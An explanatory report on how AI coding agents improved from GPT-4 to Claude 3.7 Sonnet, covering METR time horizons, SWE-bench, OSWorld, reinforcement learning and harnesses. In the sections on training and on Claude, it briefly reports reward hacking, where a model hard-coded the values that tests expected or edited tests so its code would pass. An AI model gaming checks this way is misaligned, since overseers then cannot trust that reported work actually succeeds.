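| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by using a graphics chip |

Kwa and colleagues think tasks only begin to resemble complete, paid projects when they take about an hour. A ten-minute task is more like the easiest meaningful step of a project.

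To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience but have not seen the project before. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as a one-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks in its current suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

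Next, an agent attempts each task, usually six to eight times, within token and time limits. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and people review any passes that look like cheating.

METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Fitting finds the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for an 80% chance of success gives a horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *h* is 60 minutes and β is about 0.77, so the 80% horizon is 10 minutes. The same curve predicts that the model would complete about a quarter of four-hour tasks.

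Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR gives tasks from large families less weight, so that being good at crosswords doesn't improve an agent's result too much. To calculate a confidence interval, it draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample. The interval therefore reflects how much the estimate might change with a different set of similar tasks.

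A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent can work. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, and METR ignores their speed when it calculates the horizon. The hour also assumes a person who is new to the code. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A job that takes a contractor an hour might therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

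### The results

According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks to its suite in January 2026, removed 15 and updated 53 others, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The new suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, compared with 14 before.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 37 s |
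| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min | 57 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11 min | not listed | 1 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 20 min | not listed | 2 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 min | not listed | 6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 10 min |

The intervals and the 50% horizons next to them come from the January announcement, which does not list the other three models. The remaining figures come from METR's data after METR corrected the curve fitting in March 2026. In those data, GPT-4o is at 6 minutes instead of 5. The intervals commonly extend a factor of two in each direction, so the difference between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could easily be chance.

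Uncertainty in the estimates cannot explain the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if GPT-4 were at the top of its interval and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the bottom, the horizon (the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time) would have grown more than fourfold. At the central estimates, it doubled about four times, or about once every six months. On one-hour tasks, the success rate predicted by the fitted curves rose from about 9% to 50%, and on tasks of three and a half minutes it rose from 50% to about 90%.

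The 80% horizon grew by almost the same factor, from 37 seconds to 10 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better than GPT-4 at tasks of any given length, but the tasks it could complete half the time were still about six times as long as those it could complete 80% of the time. Its 80% horizon on the original suite was 15 minutes, the figure that Ord compared with the constant-rate prediction.

Most of the growth came late in the period. In the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon rose from 3.5 to about 5 minutes, an increase well within the margin of error. It then rose twelvefold in just over nine months, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

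These multiples depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. On the original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 56 minutes, only a tenfold increase. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Zhao counts 155 tasks that appear in both suites, so the two measurements are not independent.

The harness mattered less. METR changed its evaluation software along with the tasks, and tested some models with both versions. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9 minutes with the old software and 6 with the new, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 59. On the revised tasks, the differences nearly disappeared. Both harnesses were competent, so the comparison does not show how much a crude one like AutoGPT would have shortened either model's horizon.

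For scale, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. That is about the most METR's tasks can measure, so they can no longer rank the strongest models of late 2026.

### Fixing real software: SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from work that programmers had already done for other reasons, whereas METR wrote or selected its tasks for measurement. Each SWE-bench task starts from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the project addressed it. The benchmark then checks the model's changes with tests from the project's own solution, which the model has not seen.

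Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published 2,294 of these tasks in October 2023. The best model in their main test, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2%. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model then had to write the whole change without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. In spring 2024 the Princeton group released SWE-agent, a harness with tools for searching, editing and running code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the tasks in this harness.

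Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. A bug report might leave out essential details, or the hidden tests might require a particular error message that wasn't in the report. In August 2024 OpenAI had professional programmers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound as a set called SWE-bench Verified.

Scores on the original benchmark and on SWE-bench Verified are not comparable, because the reviewers removed many tasks that were unfair or impossible. On SWE-bench Verified alone, the main results are:

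| Model | Setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | One answer, no loop | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | 22.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Anthropic's harness | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Anthropic's harness | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's harness | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same, with extra computation | 70.3% |

The fairest comparison is between agents, whose share of bugs fixed rose from about 22% to 62%. That increase includes any gain from Anthropic designing a better harness than SWE-agent. Much of the larger rise, from 2% in 2023 to 62% in early 2025, came from giving the model a loop and suitable tools.

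The extra computation in the last row was used to attempt each task several times. Anthropic's software discarded any attempt that broke the project's existing tests, which are available to any programmer working on the code, and a second model ranked the rest and chose one to submit. Eleven of the 500 tasks did not work on Anthropic's systems, and the 70.3% covers only the other 489. A single attempt succeeded on 63.7% of those, so the extra attempts added 6.6 percentage points. The 62.3% figure is also for single attempts, but it counts the eleven tasks as failures. It is the better guide to what an ordinary user could expect, since few users would run a job many times and build a model to judge the results.

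Kwa and colleagues also checked the time-horizon trend on SWE-bench Verified, whose reviewers had estimated how long each task would take. The horizon again grew exponentially, and faster than on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reviewers underestimated how long the easier tasks would take an outsider. If so, the early models' horizons were calculated as too short, which made the growth look faster than it was.

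OpenAI later found more problems with SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions, or exact details of the tasks, from memory. The projects are public and popular, so their code and its history are likely to be in training data.

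Bad tests lower every model's score and limit how high a model can score without memorised solutions. Memorised solutions raise scores, probably more for newer models, because the answers have had more opportunity to enter their training data. OpenAI's audit covered models from late 2025 and does not show how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorised. Memorisation could therefore account for some of the rise between 2023 and 2025, but probably not most of it, since METR keeps most of its tasks private and also found strong growth on them.

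Maintainers would also reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests, according to a follow-up study by METR described on the programming blog emptysqua.re. Some of the rejected solutions broke the project's conventions or damaged other code, and some did not really fix the bug. As the blog points out, people's first attempts often need changes too, and an agent might have fixed its own after a reviewer's comments. But a score of 62% did not mean that a maintainer could accept 62% of the changes without reading them.

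### Desktop control and customer service

A group led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong published OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks, in April 2024. Its 369 tasks involve programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet, an email client and an image editor. An agent might have to change a browser setting or move figures from one document to another. When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the machine, for example whether a file exists and has the right contents.

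The best agent in the original study used GPT-4 with a text description of everything on the screen. It completed about 12% of these tasks, while people completed about 72%. Agents that had only screenshots did worse. Using screenshots alone, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet later completed 22.0% at best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 28%. A month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, OpenAI had announced an agent for operating computers that scored 38%.

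So in February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a reasonable chance of fixing a bug, but it would fail most of the time at fairly simple office tasks that involved clicking. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found a similar contrast a few months later. Time horizons for programming, mathematics and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more, while those on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR cautions that the result for any single benchmark is noisy, but a factor of 40 would be hard to explain as noise. The hour-long horizon applies to software tasks that an agent can do through a command line, and METR did not claim that it applied more widely.

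Anthropic's release results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also included TAU-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers by looking up and changing records while following a company's rules. It handled 81.2% of the cases for an online shop, up from 71.5% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 58.4% of those for an airline, up from 48.8%. These are solid gains for four months, but an agent that fails about two in five airline cases is still too unreliable to serve real customers. Anthropic had also added instructions for the airline cases that encouraged the model to plan, and had raised the maximum number of steps, so improvements in the model may not account for the whole difference.

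### Was the jump as large as it looks?

The seventeenfold figure depends on using human time as a measure of difficulty. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a set of statistical methods common in educational testing. Just as an exam board can work out how hard a question is from which students answer it correctly, they worked out how hard each task was for AI from which models completed it. They then fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between this difficulty and the time humans needed for the task. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes,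 so a typical 25-minute task was scarcely harder for an AI than a typical 3-minute one.

Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether the bend helped predict results on task families they had left out of the fitting. Their models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from language models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, as one would expect if the straight line is wrong in that range.

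On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the period's rise in task length, from 3.5 to 60 minutes, was below 30 minutes. If longer tasks in this range are hardly any harder than shorter ones, a small gain in ability is enough to take a model from one end of the range to the other. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The improvement from GPT-4o to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls entirely within this range, so it may have been a smaller advance than "four times as long" suggests.

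But their analysis also gives good reason to think the overall improvement was real. Besides horizons, it produces an ability score for each model, which doesn't need to be converted into minutes. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's original estimates. By forcing a straight line through the data, METR seems to have ended up with a decent measure of ability in somewhat misleading units. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a long way ahead of GPT-4, but the claim that it could do tasks *17 times as long* is doubtful.

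The human times are also imprecise. In a March 2026 note on the choices behind its estimates, METR reported that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and an expert's estimate within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and the same was true of most of the alternatives in the note. They matter more for later models, whose horizons are near the upper end of the suite, where there are few tasks to fix the position of the curve. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices.

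METR's treatment of human failures is more questionable. It times only successful attempts, so if half the people give up on a task, its recorded length reflects only the half who could do it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, counted the failed attempts too, and the models' horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look too short lowers the horizons of both GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the ratio between them stays roughly the same.

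An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones would change the ratio. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test this without more data. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, because stronger people finish sooner, and METR would have underestimated the growth.

The 80% horizons are the least certain numbers in the table. METR (2026) explains that they are not independent of the 50% horizons, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot fit high and low success rates separately. An agent that improves on very long tasks can therefore appear to get worse at the 80% level. Occasional failures on trivial tasks also make the fitted slope too shallow, because the curve puts the failure rate on those tasks near zero. For recent models, other reasonable curves give 80% horizons up to twice as long as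 METR's. An outside critique, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fits four models that agree about past progress, but argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. On that view, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about a minute.

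## What made the later models better agents?

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, developers changed how they trained models, let them reason at length before acting, and ran them in better harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic published little about their training, so the evidence comes from a few disclosures, from a Chinese model whose developer described its method in detail, and from experiments that changed one part of an agent and kept the rest the same.

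### Training on tasks that software can check

Most of the text in a model's pretraining data is finished work. A corrected program on a code-sharing site usually appears without the earlier failed corrections, so the training data contains few examples of somebody making a bad edit, noticing it and recovering. Similarly, the kart in Ross and Bagnell's experiments was trained on few examples of recovering from the edge of the track.

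Reinforcement learning fills this gap because the model makes its own mistakes during training. For an agent that repairs programs, one round could work like this:

1. The model attempts the same repair several times, using its normal tools. The attempts differ because software chooses each token partly at random.
2. After each attempt, the training software runs a set of tests on the repaired program.
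3. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an attempt with score *r* gets the weight

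*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all the attempts at that problem. If four attempts out of 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its weight is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

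The score covers the whole attempt. An agent that makes a wrong edit, reads the error message and fixes the edit gets the full score, and training reinforces everything it did, including the wrong edit. But wrong edits are more common in failed attempts, so over many rounds training makes them less likely and makes reading the error message and trying again more likely, without anyone having to write an example of a good recovery.

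This training can't start until the model succeeds occasionally, which may be one reason it took off only in 2024. Understanding AI describes a virtuous circle in which training teaches models to reason for longer, which lets them solve harder problems, which can then be used for training. It also reports that AI companies used most of their computing power for pretraining before 2024 and shifted a growing share to post-training that year, just as agents began to improve quickly.

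The method also depends on a reliable check. In the earlier example of the shop's discount function, an agent could make the test pass by changing the expected price from 45 to 40. If the training software scored the attempt with the edited test, it would reward the agent for cheating, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the clearest public account of this kind of training in January 2025. It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual step of training on worked examples. The model solved problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and software checked its answers, for instance by comparing a number with the correct one or running a program on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but no reward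 depended on how it reasoned.

DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score the answers because models had learned to exploit such networks in large training runs. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, for 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million attempts, far more than people could have scored by hand.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. It began to check its steps and try alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. In one example, it stopped partway through some algebra, wrote of an "aha moment", and started again from the original equation.

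The training setup and data probably contributed to these habits. Part of the growth in answer length came after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum, and accuracy jumped at the same point. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. As Understanding AI points out, the data undoubtedly also included people saying things like "wait". Reinforcement learning probably made a rare existing habit common because the habit led to correct answers.

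R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, and a round of training on other kinds of text.

R1 is strong evidence that training on checkable outcomes can teach a model to correct itself, but it made those corrections within its own reasoning and was not an agent. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. R1 also had little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt took too long to test, so it was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at that work. Its largest gain on one code-editing benchmark, from 25.6% to 44.8%, came in a training stage that added software engineering examples. Skill at competition problems evidently did not carry over to software engineering by itself.

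### Does trial and error carry over better than imitation?

An agent meets files, websites and error messages that were not in its training data, so it matters whether its training carries over to unfamiliar problems. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama with each method, using the same amount of computing power for both.

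One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to follow directions through real city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text-only version and one with images. The prompt always stated the rules, so a model that understood the task could have adapted.

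| Accuracy under the changed rules (%) | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The figures for directions are the share of single steps the model got right. Fine-tuning made the model worse on every test, and on directions the model lost almost all of the ability it had before. Reinforcement learning improved the model on every test, though by only three or four points in the card game.

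The training resembled an agent's loop, because software gave the model feedback on what was wrong with its answer and let it try again. In the text version of the card game, accuracy under the new rules rose by 6 percentage points when the model could make ten attempts during training, but by only half a point when it had one.

But the title overstates the contrast. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the model before applying reinforcement learning. When they skipped this step, reinforcement learning failed completely because the model rambled and gave no answer that the software could score. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a model that had been fine-tuned too much. The experiments cover only one fairly small model on two tasks.

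Imitation can also work well if the examples are good. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that for relatively small models, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can beat reinforcement learning at reasoning. DeepSeek improved several small models this way, using R1's answers. Those answers include false starts and corrections, which most human-written solutions leave out, so a model that imitates R1 can presumably learn to recover from mistakes too. But some model has to produce those corrections first, and R1 learned to do so by trial and error.

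### What is known about Claude's training

Anthropic has never published a comparable account of how it trained the Claude models. The best evidence for a change in training comes from the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which share a knowledge cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the October 2024 version fixed far more bugs on SWE-bench Verified and improved by 7 to 10 points on customer service tasks, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 90.4% to 90.5%. Because its knowledge score barely changed, the other gains probably came from better post-training, though Anthropic does not confirm this.

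Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model that Anthropic announced with the upgrade, scored lower than the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU (80.9% against 90.4%) and on writing single Python functions (88.1% against 92.0%). Yet it solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 7 points more than the older, larger model. So knowledge and skill at writing short pieces of code can't explain all of the progress. But Haiku was much worse than the older Sonnet at customer service, which suggests that whatever Anthropic changed helped mainly with programming.

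Anthropic described some of the training for computer use, and observed that the model would correct itself and retry when it met an obstacle. But the model did not do this reliably. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use (beta)*, warned that Claude sometimes assumed an action had worked without checking, and suggested telling it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after every step.

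The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more direct. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* confirms that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason at length before answering. It also reports that, after several failed attempts at a general solution, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the values the tests expected, or edited the tests to match its code. Anthropic attributes this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning and found examples in the training records, so the model must have trained on programming tasks that rewarded it for passing tests. Anthropic made the behaviour rarer before release but did not eliminate it.

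*Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic trained the model for coding and web development, with less emphasis on competition problems in mathematics and computer science. That makes sense for a company that wants to sell agents, given what happened with R1.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with help from a larger model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private, and used it to generate training data and judge answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved the smaller model significantly (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, *Scaling Laws*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another press account, *Next-Gen Models Show Limited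 Gains*, cites anonymous insiders who said that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed worse than its size and cost would justify. SemiAnalysis's account is plausible because companies often use large models to help train small ones, but it should not count for much given Amodei's denial.

### Reasoning before acting

A model that writes out its reasoning can plan a tool call before making it and interpret the result before going on. ReAct prompted models to do this, whereas reinforcement learning trained o1 to reason at much greater length. Understanding AI argues that long reasoning needs this training because a model that had only learned to imitate would compound its errors.

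Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of this is called extended thinking, and a developer can set how many tokens the model may use for it. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), accuracy on mathematics questions rises with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor.

In the same announcement, Anthropic describes a separate improvement it calls "action scaling", the ability to keep calling tools and responding to the results until a task is complete. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet score about the same when they can take only a few steps. Both do better with more steps, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet improves faster. A model that recovers better from its mistakes would show this pattern, because extra steps are of little use to an agent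 that is stuck.

Anthropic also had its models play *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game that requires tens of thousands of button presses. Claude 3 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three of the game's bosses, and Anthropic says the model was good at trying different strategies and questioning its earlier assumptions. Anthropic credits extended thinking and "agent training" together and does not report results with either one alone.

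Results from other models show that good reasoning does not guarantee a good agent. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME math problems, while the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended thinking, solved 16.0%. Yet they scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, with 49.2% for R1 and 49.0% for Sonnet. The comparison is imperfect because R1 could not use tools and worked inside a fixed workflow.

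The evidence on o1 as an agent is mixed. It reasoned far better than any earlier OpenAI model, but developers did not adopt it widely for agents. In 2025 Understanding AI described Claude, not OpenAI's o-series, as the model of choice for agents. On METR's tasks, however, o1 had a longer time horizon than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the difference could be due to chance. o1 seems to have been a decent agent on well-defined tasks, but less capable than its reasoning ability would suggest. Price and speed may also have discouraged developers, since o1 produced many tokens before each answer and an agent may need dozens of answers.

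### Changing the harness but not the model

The Princeton researchers who built SWE-agent tested the effect of the harness by keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the model and varying its tools. On 300 of the SWE-bench tasks, the model solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files.

Small details made a surprising difference. SWE-agent normally showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time, and showing the whole file lowered the success rate from 18% to 12.7%. Its editing command rejected any change that broke the program's syntax, and without that check the rate fell to 15%. A search tool that presented results one by one, as a code editor does for people, was worse than no special search tool, because the model tended to go through every result and fill up its context.

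Anthropic took the opposite approach with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tried to leave as much control as possible to the model. Its harness for SWE-bench had a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model chose its own steps until it decided it had finished or ran out of context. AutoGPT had also left most of the control to the model, but its results were far worse.

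Anthropic's harness was not the best available. Anthropic acknowledged that other developers had greatly improved results with the same model, and *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) gives an example. At the end of December 2024, OpenHands, an open-source agent, ranked third on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and Anthropic's entry ranked ninth, although both used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the same model scored only 38.0% in a run on Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, 11 points below Anthropic's figure.

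The most useful comparison for the time horizons is between METR's old evaluation software, Vivaria, and its replacement, Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. On the new task suite, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 56 minutes in Vivaria and 57 in Inspect. The estimates were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, and 116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's later model o3.

The table compares these results with the effect of changing the model. The percentages are shares of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, except in the second row, which uses the 300-task set.

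| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness: one answer to SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| Harness: command line to SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 11% | 18% |
| Harness: Vivaria to Inspect | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 57 min |
| Model: Claude 3 Opus to upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's harness | 22.2% | 49.0% |
| Model: GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Inspect | 5 min | 57 min |

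Giving a model a loop and tools has a very large effect. Once an agent has a competent harness, changing the harness usually matters less than replacing an early-2024 model with an early-2025 one. Web browsing may be an exception, since GPT-5 scored very differently in two WebArena harnesses.

Little of the rise from 22% to 62% on SWE-bench seems to have come from Anthropic's harness being better than SWE-agent. Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024 and was roughly a match for GPT-4 Turbo, solved 22.2% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness, almost exactly what GPT-4 Turbo had solved in SWE-agent. This suggests that most of the 40-point gain came from the newer models. However, Anthropic designed the harness for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an older model may not have performed at its best in it.

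### A product that had to wait for better models

The software company StackBlitz makes Bolt.new, which builds a complete web application from a written request. Its chief executive, Eric Simons, said in a December 2024 podcast interview that the company had tried to build such a product early that year but gave up because the models could not write accurate enough code. According to Understanding AI, the developers tested a new generation of models released in the middle of the year and realised that the product was now possible.

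This is close to an experiment in which only the model changes, while the idea and the company stay the same. It also concerns a product that people paid for, whereas benchmark tasks may not resemble anything customers want. But Simons had an interest in the story, because it makes the first failure the model suppliers' fault and advertises the product as the result of a breakthrough. StackBlitz's developers had also had several more months to learn what worked, and Simons gives no figures comparing the old and new models in the same version of the software. His account supports the other evidence that better models mattered, but it would not be convincing alone.

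### How far can the causes be separated?

Newer models did much better than older ones in the same harness, so it is fairly clear that the models themselves improved. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining, post-training and longer reasoning.

Larger context windows probably don't explain why the later models were better agents. GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000 tokens was four times as large as that of the GPT-4 version METR tested, yet METR puts their horizons at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. Longer tasks may still have required a larger window, since an agent that reads dozens of files needs room for them in its context.

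Post-training is the most likely main cause of the improvement between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pretraining must have contributed as well. Later models knew more and wrote better code. Reinforcement learning depends on such abilities because it can only reinforce successes that the model already achieves occasionally. The same training might have done very little for a weaker model, so there may be no fixed share of the improvement due to each stage.

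Reasoning and training also overlap as explanations. The better reasoning of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came partly from reinforcement learning, which taught them to reason at length. The effect of the harness also depends on the model, since a simple loop that leaves every decision to the model worked poorly with GPT-4 but well with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) are more certain, arguing that major gains in capability are coming from using more computing power for reinforcement learning. They are writing mainly about 2025, when companies had greatly expanded this training, so their argument is consistent with the earlier period but doesn't show how much reinforcement learning mattered then.

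Anthropic could probably get a good estimate of what post-training added to Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running an early version with minimal fine-tuning and the final version on the same programming tasks in the same harness. Both were among the six versions covered by its safety tests, according to the system card, but the card mostly reports results for the final one.

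## Was there a threshold, and when was it crossed?

Agents improved gradually over a series of releases, but gradual improvement can make a tool useful suddenly. If explaining a job to an agent and checking the result takes longer than doing the job, people give up on the agent, as most did with AutoGPT. Once it takes even slightly less time, the agent is worth using every day. One can argue that this change came in mid-2024, in February 2025 or in late 2025, or that agents kept improving without crossing any threshold.

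### When does delegating save time?

Suppose a task takes a person *H* minutes. Delegating it costs *k* minutes of the person's time for writing the instructions and checking the result, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the agent fails, the person does the task alone. On average, delegating then costs *k* + (1 − *p*)*H* minutes, compared with *H* for doing the task unaided, so it saves time only if

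*pH* > *k*

Suppose that explaining a task and checking the result takes *k* = 10 minutes, and that the agent succeeds half the time. GPT-4 had that success rate on tasks of about 4 minutes, so delegating one took 10 + 2 = 12 minutes on average, three times as long as doing it without the agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had it on one-hour tasks, so delegating one took 10 + 30 = 40 minutes on average, a saving of 20. Delegation saves time only on the longer task, even though the success rate is the same.

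GPT-4's users could also have gambled on longer tasks. The table below applies the formula to one-hour tasks for six models and three values of *k*. It uses METR's 50% horizons and, for simplicity, gives every model the slope METR fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Positive numbers are minutes saved per task.

| Model | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −4 | −14 | −24 |
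| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −2 | −12 | −22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | +3 | −7 | −17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | +8 | −2 | −12 |
| o1 (December 2024) | +15 | +5 | −5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | +20 | +10 | 0 |

If instructing and checking the model takes ten minutes, delegation starts to save time in June 2024. If it takes twenty, that happens in December, and if it takes thirty, delegating to Claude 3.7 Sonnet neither saves nor loses time. People may therefore disagree about the date partly because their work needs different amounts of checking. The numbers are only rough, since METR's horizons have wide margins of error and its tasks come with clear instructions, which real work often lacks.

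The formula also assumes that the person notices every failure. Suppose someone delegates ten one-hour tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five of them fail. With *k* at 10, the person spends 100 minutes instructing and checking and 300 minutes redoing the failed tasks, for a total of 400 minutes instead of the 600 needed without the agent. If the person misses one of the five failures and later spends eight hours finding and repairing it, the total becomes 820 minutes, which is longer than doing all the tasks without the agent. More careful checking reduces this risk but raises *k*.

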